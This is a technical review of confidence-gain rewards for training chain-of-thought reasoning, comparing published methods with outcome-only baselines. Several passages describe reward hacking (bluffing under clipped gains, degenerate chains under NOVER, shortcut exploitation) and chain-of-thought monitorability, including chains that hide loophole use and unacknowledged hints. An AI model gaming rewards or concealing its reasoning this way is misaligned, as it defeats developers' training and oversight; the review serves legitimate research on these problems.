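The confidence gain measures only whether a chain is *helpful*, meaning that it raises the model's confidence in the reference answer. It measures this cleanly only if the prompts with and without the chain are otherwise identical. The gain does not measure whether the chain is *correct*, meaning that its steps are true and follow from the question or from earlier steps. It also does not measure whether the chain is *used*, meaning that changing it would change the model's own answer or the probability of that answer.

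A high gain is fairly good evidence that the model used the chain. If adding the chain raises the probability of the reference answer from 0.20 to 0.80, something in the text must have changed the prediction, but the gain doesn't show which part. A low gain doesn't show that the model ignored the chain, since a model that gives the answer 77 a probability of 0.95 without a chain might still follow a faulty chain to 78. The gain is much weaker evidence that the steps are correct, because the program never checks them.

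### Hard cases

A chain that only states the answer, such as "The answer is 77", can receive as high a reward as a full derivation. The statement is true and the model uses it, but it contains no reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that reach right answers to science questions by guessing and then verifying. It conjectures that outcome-only training encourages this because the reward does not distinguish a derived answer from one found by search. A gain reward does not distinguish them either.

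**A flawed argument can reach the right answer.** Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. The problem is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which also has an area of 4.5. Because the chain of thought ends with the correct number, it would almost certainly earn a high gain.

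A sound chain can gain little on an easy question. If the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.95, even a perfect chain can gain at most 0.05 nats.

If the model has settled on its answer before it starts writing the chain, it should be about as confident when answering directly, so the gain is rightly small. The gain is more misleading when the model commits to an answer in the first few lines and spends the rest of the chain justifying it, because the whole chain then gets credit for confidence gained in the opening lines.

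Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, found that confidence rose early when models took shortcuts. They tracked confidence after every step and used the area under the curve to flag chains with an early rise. In one experiment, each mathematics question's number was secretly its answer, and the model learned to exploit this. Confidence in the reference answer separated shortcut chains from the others with an AUC of 0.947.

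In another experiment, the checker also accepted any number divisible by 5. The same score then had an AUC of 0.100, far worse than guessing. The model was committing early to answers other than the reference, so its confidence in the reference stayed low. A score based on the concentration of the model's own answer distribution had an AUC of 0.904. Confidence in the reference answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model arrived at a different answer.

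### Right and wrong answers with and without a chain

He and colleagues measured the gain on real chains before any training. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M answer each problem once directly and once after a chain, using 500 problems from GSM8K and 500 from LogicTree, their own set of logic puzzles. The table gives the average gain in nats per token of the reference answer.

| Direct answer | Answer after the chain | GSM8K | LogicTree |
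|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +2.46 | +1.81 |
| Right | Right | −0.47 | −4.76 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −4.32 | −1.13 |
| Right | Wrong | −5.00 | −3.79 |

He and colleagues conclude from the top row that effective chains substantially raise confidence in the right answer. This is close to true by definition, because when the model's answer changes from wrong to right, the right answer has usually become more probable, whatever the chain contains. The row is a useful check that the score follows changes in the answer, but it does not test the reasoning. He and colleagues list the lack of human annotation of chain quality as a limitation. They also print a LogicTree response in which both answers are right, although the chain is a six-point plan to identify the conditions, check consistency and so on, and contains no deductions.

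The right-to-right row is harder to interpret. When the model answers correctly both with and without a chain, a reward built on these numbers would give the average chain a negative score. DRER's tanh turns the GSM8K average into −0.44 and the LogicTree average into almost −1.

In group-relative training, a negative reward does harm only if competing chains for the same question score higher. This does not happen on GSM8K. Among questions that the model answers correctly without a chain, chains that keep the right answer have an average log gain of −0.47, while chains that lose it average −5.00. On LogicTree the order is reversed, and chains that keep the right answer average −4.76 while those that lose it average −3.79. If these averages also hold within single questions, a reward based only on the log gain would favour chains that turn a right answer into a wrong one. DRER mostly avoids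 this because tanh maps both averages to nearly −1 and a right answer earns 3.5 points more than a wrong one.

He et al. do not explain the figure of −4.76, but their pseudo-code gives some support to the mismatch in answer format suggested earlier. It formats the reference answer before adding it to the direct prompt, but pastes it unformatted into the chain's response. If the measurement used the same code, the model may have assigned the pasted answer a low probability because of its layout. But that penalty would presumably affect all the LogicTree rows, so the true wrong-to-right gain would be even larger than 1.81.

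A chain can also lower confidence regardless of its content. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer chains were associated with lower log-probabilities for the reference answer. They suggest that a chain may hurt because it separates the answer from the question, or because the starting model had not learned to answer after a chain. Either effect could plausibly explain a loss of 0.47 nats per token, but a loss of 4.76 seems too large for either to explain.

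### Measuring whether the model uses its chain

The Stanford researchers measured use more directly. Their metric, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain off after each token and forces the model to answer. Let y be the answer that the model gave after its full chain of T tokens, and let pₖ be the probability of y after only the first k tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T.

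JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, y and anything else. The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities of y are equal, 0.19 nats when they are 0.20 and 0.80, and at most 0.69 nats. A CIR near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer early in the chain as at the end.

A second metric, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the chain alone. A program deletes the answer from the chain wherever it appears word for word. GPT-4o-mini then follows the chain to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this test permissive because a chain can pass without containing every necessary step. A chain can also pass when the two matching answers are wrong.

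The researchers trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of more than 100 tasks with automatic checkers. The tasks include ciphers, small sudokus, matrix rotations, geometry and the Tower of Hanoi. They chose tasks that the starting model sometimes but not always got right, and preferred those with more than two possible answers. Each run used GRPO with an outcome-only reward, 20,000 training examples and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

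CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17, so outcome-only training does not reliably improve the two properties, though it does not usually damage them either. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On the small sudokus, for example, the trained model restated the rules, wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers, and then gave an answer. A Llama model trained on a similar puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its prompt.

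The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to answer directly. On tasks where both metrics had ended below 0.15, direct answering was 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average than training with reasoning. On the other tasks, training with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. Because this comparison uses only accuracy, it is persuasive evidence that the low scores identify chains the model does not need.

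On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, however, outcome-only training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Tasks with low scores could also benefit from reasoning. On eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate chains from OpenAI's o3-mini, without training it on the answers. With 64 such chains per task, CIR after reinforcement learning rose from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. With enough examples, accuracy also improved, from around 30% to between 50% and 63%. The model apparently could use good chains on these tasks but rarely wrote any for outcome-only training to reinforce.

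CIR scores the model's own answer, while the confidence gain scores the reference answer. CIR also compares the full chain with every shorter version of it, while the gain compares it with no chain. The table shows how much these differences matter for some invented chains about the sum of the primes below 20. In every row except the second, the probabilities change only at the end of the chain.

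| Chain | Change in probability | Log gain for 77 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derives 77 | 77: 0.20 to 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| States 77 at once, then carries on | 77: 0.20 to 0.80 | 1.39 | Near 0 |
| Leads the model from 77 to 78 | 77: 0.80 to 0.10; 78: 0.10 to 0.80 | −2.08 | 0.28 |
| Derives 77 when the model already knows it | 77: 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

CIR detects text that continues after the answer is settled, which the gain misses. But CIR is highest for the chain that misleads the model, because that chain has a large effect. Neither CIR nor the gain checks the reasoning steps themselves. The Stanford researchers say CIR resembles the metric in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which is meant to detect plausible chains that hide how a model exploited a loophole.

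### Rewarding use and sufficiency

The Stanford researchers also added each metric to the outcome reward. To save compute, they calculated CIR at ten points in the chain instead of at every token. They found that a weight of 1 gave the best balance for either metric. Both metrics rose, and rewarding one generally raised the other. Accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. Three more runs with CIR at a weight of 0.8 also ended at about the same accuracy, although the outcome-only model learned faster at first. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks that the starting model almost never solved.

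A model could raise SR by copying the question into its chain, so the researchers tried a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. This score also rose, which makes simple copying an unlikely explanation, but the chains could still be incorrect.

Some of the printed examples are plainly wrong. One task asks for the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained with CIR wrote two lists of about twenty unexplained numbers each and answered 557. The model trained with SR concluded that the minimum was −1 because both possible patterns needed the same number of swaps. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini check the chains for concrete steps and explicit calculations. Both became more common with these rewards, but invented calculations could pass such a check.

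Yu, Chen and colleagues (*CRoS*, 2026) tested the same rewards on another model and got much worse results for CIR. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two Reasoning Gym tasks and tested it on 100 problems from each of five others.

| Training reward | Accuracy on the five new tasks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.0% |
| Outcome only | 41.8% |
| Outcome and CIR | 34.2% |
| Outcome and SR | 43.8% |
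| Outcome and CRoS | 46.8% |

With CIR, chains averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under outcome-only training. A judging model considered 31% of the steps informative, down from 52%. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave out useful information, so that its answer depended more on chance and changed easily when they cut the chain. On the two training tasks, CIR lowered accuracy by only two points. The Stanford researchers used a different model and mostly tested on the tasks they had trained on, and each of these differences may explain part of the disagreement.

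CRoS, the reward that did best, compares the chain with a version whose lines are in random order. A frozen copy of the starting model scores the final answer after each version. The reward depends on how far scrambling lowers the answer's log-probability per token, and only correct responses receive it. CRoS is therefore also a kind of confidence gain, measured against a scrambled chain instead of no chain. The score after the scrambled version differs from chain to chain, so it does not cancel within a group as the direct-answer score does.

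Scrambling also limits the reward for simply stating the answer, because the statement appears in both the original and scrambled chains and adds little to the difference between them. When Yu, Chen and colleagues inserted an answer-revealing sentence at various points in existing chains, the CRoS score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12, while a metric based on cutting chains short ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. CRoS is weak on sound arguments whose steps work in any order. For example, a chain that checks five independent cases might earn almost nothing.

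### Ways to game a gain reward

The model writes its chain without seeing the reference answer, so it cannot copy the answer, but it can guess. Suppose the reference answer is 77, and the model gives it a probability of 0.20 when answering directly. When writing a chain, the model picks an answer at random according to its own probabilities, states it and sticks to it. The probability of 77 then rises to, say, 0.99 one time in five and falls to 0.001 the rest of the time, so the model is right no more often than before.

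The average log gain from this bluff is −3.92 nats, so RLP discourages it. DRER's gain term averages −0.62, which also discourages it. RLPR gives a reward of 0.79 when the guess is right and, because it clips losses, 0 when the guess is wrong. The average is 0.16, more than the 0 it gives a chain that leaves the model unsure. By the formula, then, clipping at zero rewards bluffing. Only experiments can show how often models learn to do it.

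Leakage is a more direct danger when one model writes text to help another. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them. The rewriter could succeed by putting the answer in the question. To prevent this, the method penalises the rewriter when its changes make the reference answer much more predictable to a judge model. Gain-based training rewards essentially the same increase, so a large rise in confidence can indicate either good reasoning or a leak.

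The measured gain could also rise because training on chains makes the model worse at answering directly. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that when models that can answer with or without reasoning were trained in their no-reasoning mode, much of the improvement came from reusing behaviour from their reasoning mode. This is indirect evidence that the two ways of answering are linked, so training only on chains may also change direct answering.

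The clearest evidence of gaming comes from *NOVER* (2025), which rewards chains for making the reference answer more probable. It does not subtract a direct-answer score, on the grounds that GRPO's normalisation makes this redundant. With only this reward and one for correct formatting, training failed. Some chains became extremely long and garbled, while others shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the question's subject.

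NOVER attributes the long chains to a mismatch between the model and the separate copy that scored its chains. Its formula suggests another reason. The formula divides the reference answer's log-probability by 1 + ln(chain length), then converts the result into a perplexity, for which lower is better. If the answer's log-probability is −1 nat per token, lengthening the chain from 100 to 1,000 tokens improves the perplexity from 1.20 to 1.13 without any change in confidence. Because the reward depends on each chain's rank in its group, even a small improvement can increase the reward.

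NOVER updates the scoring copy every 100 steps, adds a bonus for chains that are both shorter and better than others in the group, and gives no reward to badly formatted responses. Updating the copy helped considerably, but the chains still occasionally grew out of control. With all three safeguards, training remained stable.

### Reading chains for oversight

Developers also use chains to look for misbehaviour, such as code written only to pass the visible tests. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove that a chain can help an ideal monitor only if it carries information about the model's output beyond what the prompt provides. They also prove that carrying such information is not enough. A justification written after the fact, or a chain that quotes part of the output, carries it but may not reveal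 what the monitor needs to know.

Anwar and colleagues nevertheless use this information as a reward. For each response, they estimate the pointwise mutual information between the chain and the model's own output, averaging over the chains in the same group. The reward therefore compares a chain with other chains rather than with direct answering. They worried that the model would learn to copy its output into the chain, but did not observe this. Both they and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cap the reward, so that making an already informative chain more informative does not increase it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also applies the reward's update only to the chain's tokens, so the reward does not directly train the model to change its outputs.

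Yu, Chen and colleagues tested oversight by adding hints to questions, such as a claim that a professor favours a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain acknowledged the hint 18.8% of the time after outcome-only training, 10.7% with CIR and 34.0% with CRoS. But the model trained with CRoS was more sycophantic (0.218 against 0.139 for outcome-only training) and less likely to decline questions it should not answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its chain is more likely to carry a bad answer from the chain into its final response.

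## Comparisons with outcome-only training on checkable answers

Developers who reward confidence gains mostly hope the model will give more correct answers. A checker can count correct answers on mathematics problems, logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions, so researchers can directly compare this reward with one based only on whether the final answer is correct.

### What a fair comparison needs

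Training on almost any sensible reward improves a model on the kind of question it practises, so an improvement over the untrained model is weak evidence that a gain term helps. A better test compares the trained model with a second copy trained on the same questions, with the same amount of compute, using only the outcome reward. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) follows this design to test a reward that includes another model's judgements. Its two runs use the same starting model, optimiser, settings, evaluation and random seeds, and differ only in the reward.

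One run of each method is not enough to compare them, because chance affects which responses the model samples and learns from. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model twice with the same outcome-only reward, and the two accuracies differed by more than three percentage points, which is larger than many of the reported differences between rewards.

Gupta and Joshi note that the same method scores differently in papers that use different graders. Even an untrained model's score can vary between papers. Qwen3-4B-Base scores 48.5% on MATH-500 according to Kao and colleagues and 62.6% according to *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*. Almost all of this gap must come from how the researchers prompted the model, sampled its answers and graded them, so it makes little sense to compare one paper's gain reward with another paper's baseline.

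Training runs with the same number of steps can also use different amounts of compute. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, training one model on the same questions took 45 hours with exact matching, 55 with a rule-based checker and 59 with VeriFree.

### DRER on LogicTree

He and colleagues tested DRER on LogicTree, a benchmark they built for the purpose. A program combines seven rules of deduction into a tree up to eight levels deep, then fills it with unrelated statements about the world, so knowing about their subjects does not help. One puzzle has the premises "A or B", "not A", "if B then C" and "if C, then D implies E", where B is about coral reefs and C is about olive oil. The model must judge the claim "It is a misconception that D implies E". The claim is false because the premises establish B, then C, then that D implies E.

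LogicTree has 9,600 questions, 8,000 of them for training. The harder puzzles also ask about intermediate conclusions, and the model gets credit only if all its answers are right. Each logical structure appears in five versions with different statements, so consistency can be measured by how often the model solves all five.

He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M for 400 steps with DAPO and DRER. Its average accuracy on LogicTree rose from 13% to 60%, and its accuracy on the deepest puzzles rose from zero to 31%. The model solved all five versions of 41% of the structures, compared with 1% before training. It scored higher than much larger models, including Qwen3-235B at 53%, but those models had not been trained on LogicTree.

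These are large improvements, but DAPO alone would have produced some of them, since it trains on the same puzzles and rewards right answers. He and colleagues' table of final accuracies omits plain DAPO and plain GRPO. They compare DRER with these baselines only in training curves, from which they conclude that DRER learns faster and ends with higher accuracy, though in one place they more cautiously call its performance "significantly higher or comparable". They report no repeated runs.

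The comparison also changes two things at once, because DRER adds both the gain term and a length adjustment that shrinks the advantages of unusually long or short responses. The length adjustment probably explains much of the reported 75% reduction in tokens, since a right answer that is far too long receives almost no reinforcement. Its effect on accuracy is harder to predict because it also shrinks negative advantages, so training does less to discourage overlong wrong answers. He and colleagues did not train a model with only one of the two components, so the curves cannot show which one helped.

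The DRER paper also reports that the gain reward rose sharply during training, and presents this as proof that the chains became more useful. But outcome-only training would probably raise it too, because as a model learns to reason its way to right answers, those answers become more probable after its chains. Plotting the gain during a plain DAPO run would show how much of the rise is due to DRER.

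The results on other benchmarks have the same gap. The table compares the trained model only with the untrained one, in percent.

| Benchmark | Untrained | DAPO and DRER |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.8 | 16.5 |
| MMLU-redux (general knowledge) | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| ZebraLogic (grid puzzles) | 30.9 | 33.4 |
| ProntoQA (deduction) | 41.0 | 45.0 |

Training on abstract logic puzzles seems to help a little on other tasks, even in mathematics, but this could be equally true of outcome-only training.

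DRER adds a probability score to the task reward. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), which trains models to locate objects in images, criticizes this kind of sum because it rewards a good chain and a good answer separately, with no extra credit for achieving both in one response. The paper's own method gives a larger bonus to a supportive chain if the predicted location is accurate enough. The criticism probably matters less for DRER, because when a chain makes a short reference answer very likely, the model will usually give that answer.

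### RLPR against rule-based rewards

Yu and colleagues compared RLPR with outcome-only training, which used a 0-or-1 reward from a rule-based checker, on three families of models. They trained on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over four general and three mathematical benchmarks.

| Starting model | Untrained | Rule-based reward | RLPR |
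|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |

RLPR has the higher average for all three models, but for Qwen and Gemma the rule-based, outcome-only reward achieves about nine-tenths of RLPR's improvement. The difference is large only for Llama, which improves by 6.7 points with RLPR and 2.9 with the rule-based reward. RLPR's largest advantage on Llama, 8.3 points, is on held-out questions from the same collection as the training data.

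The baseline's rule-based checker appears to reject many correct answers to general questions (its AUC is 0.61), so the baseline models learned from many wrong labels. RLPR's advantage may come entirely from recognising correct answers more reliably, and not from the quality of the chains. That would still be a good reason to use RLPR where no reliable checker exists, but it is not evidence that rewarding helpful reasoning works better than rewarding correct answers.

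Yu and colleagues also compare RLPR with General Reasoner, another group's method, which checks answers with a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model instead of rules. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 52.0%, 1.6 points below RLPR and slightly below the rule-based reward. This suggests that the weakness of the rule-based checker explains less of RLPR's advantage, although the trained checker was only modestly better on general questions.

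RLPR's filter, which discards uninformative groups, may also explain its advantage over the rule-based baseline. Without the filter, RLPR scored 52.5% on TheoremQA and 55.1% on Minerva, while the baseline scored 52.2% and 54.9%. Yu and colleagues do not specify in their main text whether the baseline had a comparable filter. If it had none, nearly all of RLPR's advantage on these two benchmarks would come from filtering, which outcome-only training can also use, as DAPO does.

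The choice of questions mattered about as much as the choice of reward. Yu and colleagues also trained a model with the rule-based reward on mathematics problems alone. Training on general questions instead raised accuracy by 1.9 points on TheoremQA and 4.3 on Minerva. Replacing the rule-based reward with RLPR added another 3.2 and 1.6 points, respectively.

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues avoided the weak-checker problem by training on mathematics, where rule-based checking works well. They added their probability score to the rule-based reward, arguing that a 0-or-1 reward misses useful distinctions. For example, if the right answer is 200, then 199 is generally better than 1. This is plausible when the error is a small slip in arithmetic, but a number can also be close by accident. Accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA but fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva. The TheoremQA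 gain is about 30 of 747 questions, which is not negligible, but the Minerva result does not confirm it.

Yu and colleagues combined the two rewards by adding their advantages. If both advantages are scaled as usual in GRPO, the probability score gets as much weight as correctness. In a group where half the answers are right, training could then make a right answer less probable if its probability score is more than one standard deviation below the mean. DRER gives correctness much more weight, so this experiment is only weak evidence about DRER.

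### Log-probability rewards against exact matching

Kwiatkowski and colleagues came closer to a fair test. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems with short answers from MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). They ran all the main methods with RLOO, the same learning rate, eight questions per step and 32 chains per question, using two random seeds for each. The outcome-only reward was 100 for an exact match with the reference answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for an unreadable one.

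They measured accuracy with both ordinary sampling and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. They also measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability the model gives each token of the reference answer. For example, a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.5. In each pair below, the first number is for the outcome-only reward and the second is for the log-probability reward.

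| Model and data | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 43.3 | 41.4 / 34.7 | 13.9 / 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 56.8 | 55.4 / 44.2 | 8.3 / 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 32.4 | 28.5 / 18.0 | 16.9 / 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 37.9 | 38.6 / 25.8 | 34.9 / 1.8 |

With greedy decoding, log-probability and outcome-only rewards perform about equally well, except that log-probability is clearly better for Llama on DeepScaleR. With sampled answers, log-probability scores 7 to 13 points lower. Its perplexity is far lower throughout. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, outcome-only training raised perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9, although accuracy improved.

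Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that all the probability-based rewards beat the outcome-only reward under greedy decoding when training uses 32 chains per question. The last row of their table, as shown here, is a small exception. The advantage also depends on the number of chains. With four per question, the log-probability reward was better only for Llama on DeepScaleR and was about 1.5 points worse in the other three cases.

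### Why sampled answers get worse

The three measures disagree because the rewards train models to handle uncertainty differently. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, a chain of thought narrows the answer to two candidates, the first right 60% of the time and the second 40%. One model gives the candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while another gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

Under greedy decoding, both models always choose the first candidate and are right 60% of the time. With sampling, the hedging model sometimes picks the second candidate, and its accuracy is

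0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52,

while the confident model stays at almost 0.60. But the hedging model assigns the right answer an average log-probability of

0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67,

compared with −1.85 for the confident one. If each answer is a single token, their perplexities are 2.0 and 6.3.

A log-probability reward therefore trains the model to hedge, while an outcome-only reward trains it to commit to its best guess. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They believe sampling is also why Tang and colleagues found log-probability rewards disappointing on MATH.

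Hedging does little harm when a developer needs only one answer and can decode greedily. It does more harm if the program samples its answers, but it is useful if someone will use the probabilities to judge how much to trust the answer.

VeriFree's reward, the sequence probability, provides a check on this explanation. It has the same expected value as a reward for exact matches, so it should produce little hedging. As expected, training with it gave sampled accuracy close to that of outcome-only training. The two were about equal for Llama on both datasets, and VeriFree's reward was about two points lower for Qwen. Its greedy accuracy was higher in all four cases, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

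### How far the study applies to gain rewards

Kwiatkowski and colleagues do not subtract a direct-answer score, but RLOO would have cancelled it out. Their log-probability results would therefore have been the same with an unclipped log gain such as RLP's, if the rest of the update were unchanged.

Unlike RLP and RLPR, their method also trains the model to give the reference answer after each chain. This training acts directly on the answer probabilities, so it may cause much of the hedging. A gain reward used to train only the chain could still favour chains that leave the answer open, but sampled accuracy might fall less.

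The mean token probability is this study's closest match to RLPR, but it lacks RLPR's clipping and filter. It beat outcome-only training by 0.9 to 2.2 points in all four cases under greedy decoding, but was 3 to 10 points worse with sampled answers. Yu and colleagues sampled Qwen's answers at the same temperature and found no such gap. The additional training on reference answers may explain the disagreement, although the models, data and graders also differed.

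The study's use of exact matching could favour probability-based rewards. A correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong in both training and testing, so a model scores higher if it learns how the dataset writes its answers. Training directly on the reference answers teaches this quickly. Some of the higher greedy accuracy could therefore reflect better formatting rather than better reasoning.

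### Newer comparisons

The choice of outcome-only baseline makes a large difference in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (March 2026). The paper compares several rewards on two larger models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, using RLOO with sixteen responses per question. The training questions came from either MATH or university-level subjects other than mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks.

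| Model and training data | Exact match | Rule-based checker | VeriFree | CER | Rules and CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, general | 46.5 | 47.6 | 44.9 | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| 8B, general | 49.5 | 51.7 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| 4B, mathematics | 40.5 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 48.2 |
| 8B, mathematics | 44.7 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 51.4 |

On mathematics, VeriFree beats exact matching by 4 to 5 points but loses to the rule-based checker by 2 to 3, so probability rewards can look clearly better or clearly worse depending on the baseline. Unlike VeriFree and exact matching, the rule-based checker accepts many equivalent forms of a right answer. Yu and colleagues also found that VeriFree trailed a rule-based reward, 49.4% to 52.6%.

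CER, the paper's own reward, gives partial credit for answers that tend to follow the same chains as the reference answer. For an answer a and the sixteen sampled chains z₁ to z₁₆, it is

R(a) = Σⱼ P(a | zⱼ) P(a* | zⱼ) / Σⱼ P(a | zⱼ),

where a* is the reference answer. This is an average of the reference answer's probability over the chains, in which chains that make a likely count for more. In one example the right answer is 14, and the model's answers of 14, 13 and 94 earn 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004.

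CER is a graded outcome reward, so two responses with the same final answer always get the same score, however different their chains are. Like RLPR, it still beats the rule-based reward on general questions, where rules often fail, and roughly ties with it on mathematics. Adding it to the rule-based reward improves the average by 0.3 to 1.4 points. A probability-based reward can therefore beat a 0-or-1 reward without scoring the reasoning, which makes it harder to attribute RLPR's advantage to better chains. However, the differences are small, and the paper reports repeated evaluations but no repeated training runs.

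In October 2026, Kao and colleagues partially replicated RLPR. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with RLPR raised its average accuracy on the same seven benchmarks from 35.0% to 56.2%, so the method works on a newer model. They did not train that model with an outcome-only reward, and the rule-based result in their table is Yu and colleagues' figure for Qwen2.5-7B. They therefore did not test RLPR's advantage over outcome-only training.

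Kao and colleagues' own method, RLCPR, reached 58.0%. It keeps RLPR's reward but changes which questions the model trains on and how long its chains become. Before training on a question, RLCPR appends "In short, the answer is" and measures the entropy of the model's next three tokens. It skips most of the questions on which the model is very uncertain, because their chains tend to receive nearly identical scores. It also penalises length in groups whose chains are all long and have similar scores. After 320 steps, RLCPR had generated 0.75 billion tokens, compared with RLPR's 1.99 billion, and was more accurate on MMLU-Pro.

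This improvement is larger than the one-point advantage Yu and colleagues found for RLPR over rule-based rewards with Qwen. Kao and colleagues' ablation also supports the suspicion about filtering. Its baseline, probably RLPR without the filter, scored 57.8% on Minerva, while full RLPR scored 61.5%. Any comparison of rewards therefore needs to use the same question selection for each reward.

The models in these comparisons have at most 8 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to larger models, which answer more questions correctly without a chain and so have less confidence to gain from one. The table lists differences in percentage points, where a positive number means the probability-based reward did better.

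| Study | Reward | Outcome-only baseline | Difference | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Correctness plus DRER's log gain | DAPO and GRPO | Shown only in curves, which favour DRER | Length adjustment added at the same time; no repeated runs |
| Yu and colleagues, general questions | RLPR's clipped probability gain | Rule-based checker | +1.0 (Qwen), +3.8 (Llama), +0.7 (Gemma) | Weak checker; possible difference in filtering |
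| Yu and colleagues, mathematics | Rules plus probability score | Rule-based checker | +4.0 (TheoremQA), −1.0 (Minerva) | Only two benchmarks, which disagree |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Log-probability | Exact match, with some credit for format | −0.4 to +3.9 greedy; −6.7 to −12.8 sampled | Additional training on reference answers; exact-match grading |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* | VeriFree's sequence probability | Rule-based checker | −2.2 to −3.3 | VeriFree gives no credit for equivalent wording; no repeated training runs |
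| *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* | Rules plus CER | Rule-based checker | +0.3 to +1.4 | CER scores answers, not chains; no repeated training runs |

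## Gain rewards on ordinary text and long answers

The comparisons so far used questions with short answers that a program can check. No program can reliably judge an essay, a piece of advice or a proof in ordinary language. For such tasks, developers usually train models to imitate good examples (supervised fine-tuning) or collect human ratings, which is slow and expensive. Computing a confidence gain requires only a reference text, and the next words of any document can serve as one.

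Hatamizadeh and colleagues illustrate RLP on its project page with a sentence about how plants, algae and bacteria make food. In its chain, the model identifies the sun as the energy source for this process and predicts that the next word is "sunlight". The prediction is correct, so the chain earns a reward without anyone having to label anything.

Reasoning helps less with predicting most words, because many are obvious from the words before them and others, such as the name of a minor character, are impossible to work out. The method therefore depends on finding enough places where reasoning does help, and on the model applying what it learns there to real questions.

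### Earlier attempts

Quiet-STaR (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) rewards a model for writing short rationales that help it predict the next token. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that models tend to exploit this kind of reward by repeating the target token in the rationale. The model can't see that token when it writes the rationale, and a log-probability reward discourages confident wrong guesses. But in both Quiet-STaR and RLP, a rationale that only names a likely next word can still earn as much as one that explains why that word is likely.

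In *On Reward Functions for Self-Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Supervised Datasets*, Foster, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked which reward suits learning to reason from pretraining text. They found that the choice of reward affects what reasoning a model learns and where in a text it gets rewarded. Their reward, Reasoning Advantage, helped models improve on questions with free-form answers. On general text, they used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed collection of chains. They concluded that future work should try more powerful algorithms that explore new chains during training. RLP does this, since the current model writes new chains at every step.

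### RLP on a small model

Hatamizadeh and colleagues used RLP to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on 1 billion tokens of academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same tokens with ordinary next-token prediction (continued pretraining). They then post-trained both copies and the original model in the same way, with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by outcome-only reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems.

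The table gives accuracy in percent on five mathematical benchmarks and three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

| | Original model | Continued pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.2 | 36.9 | 38.1 |
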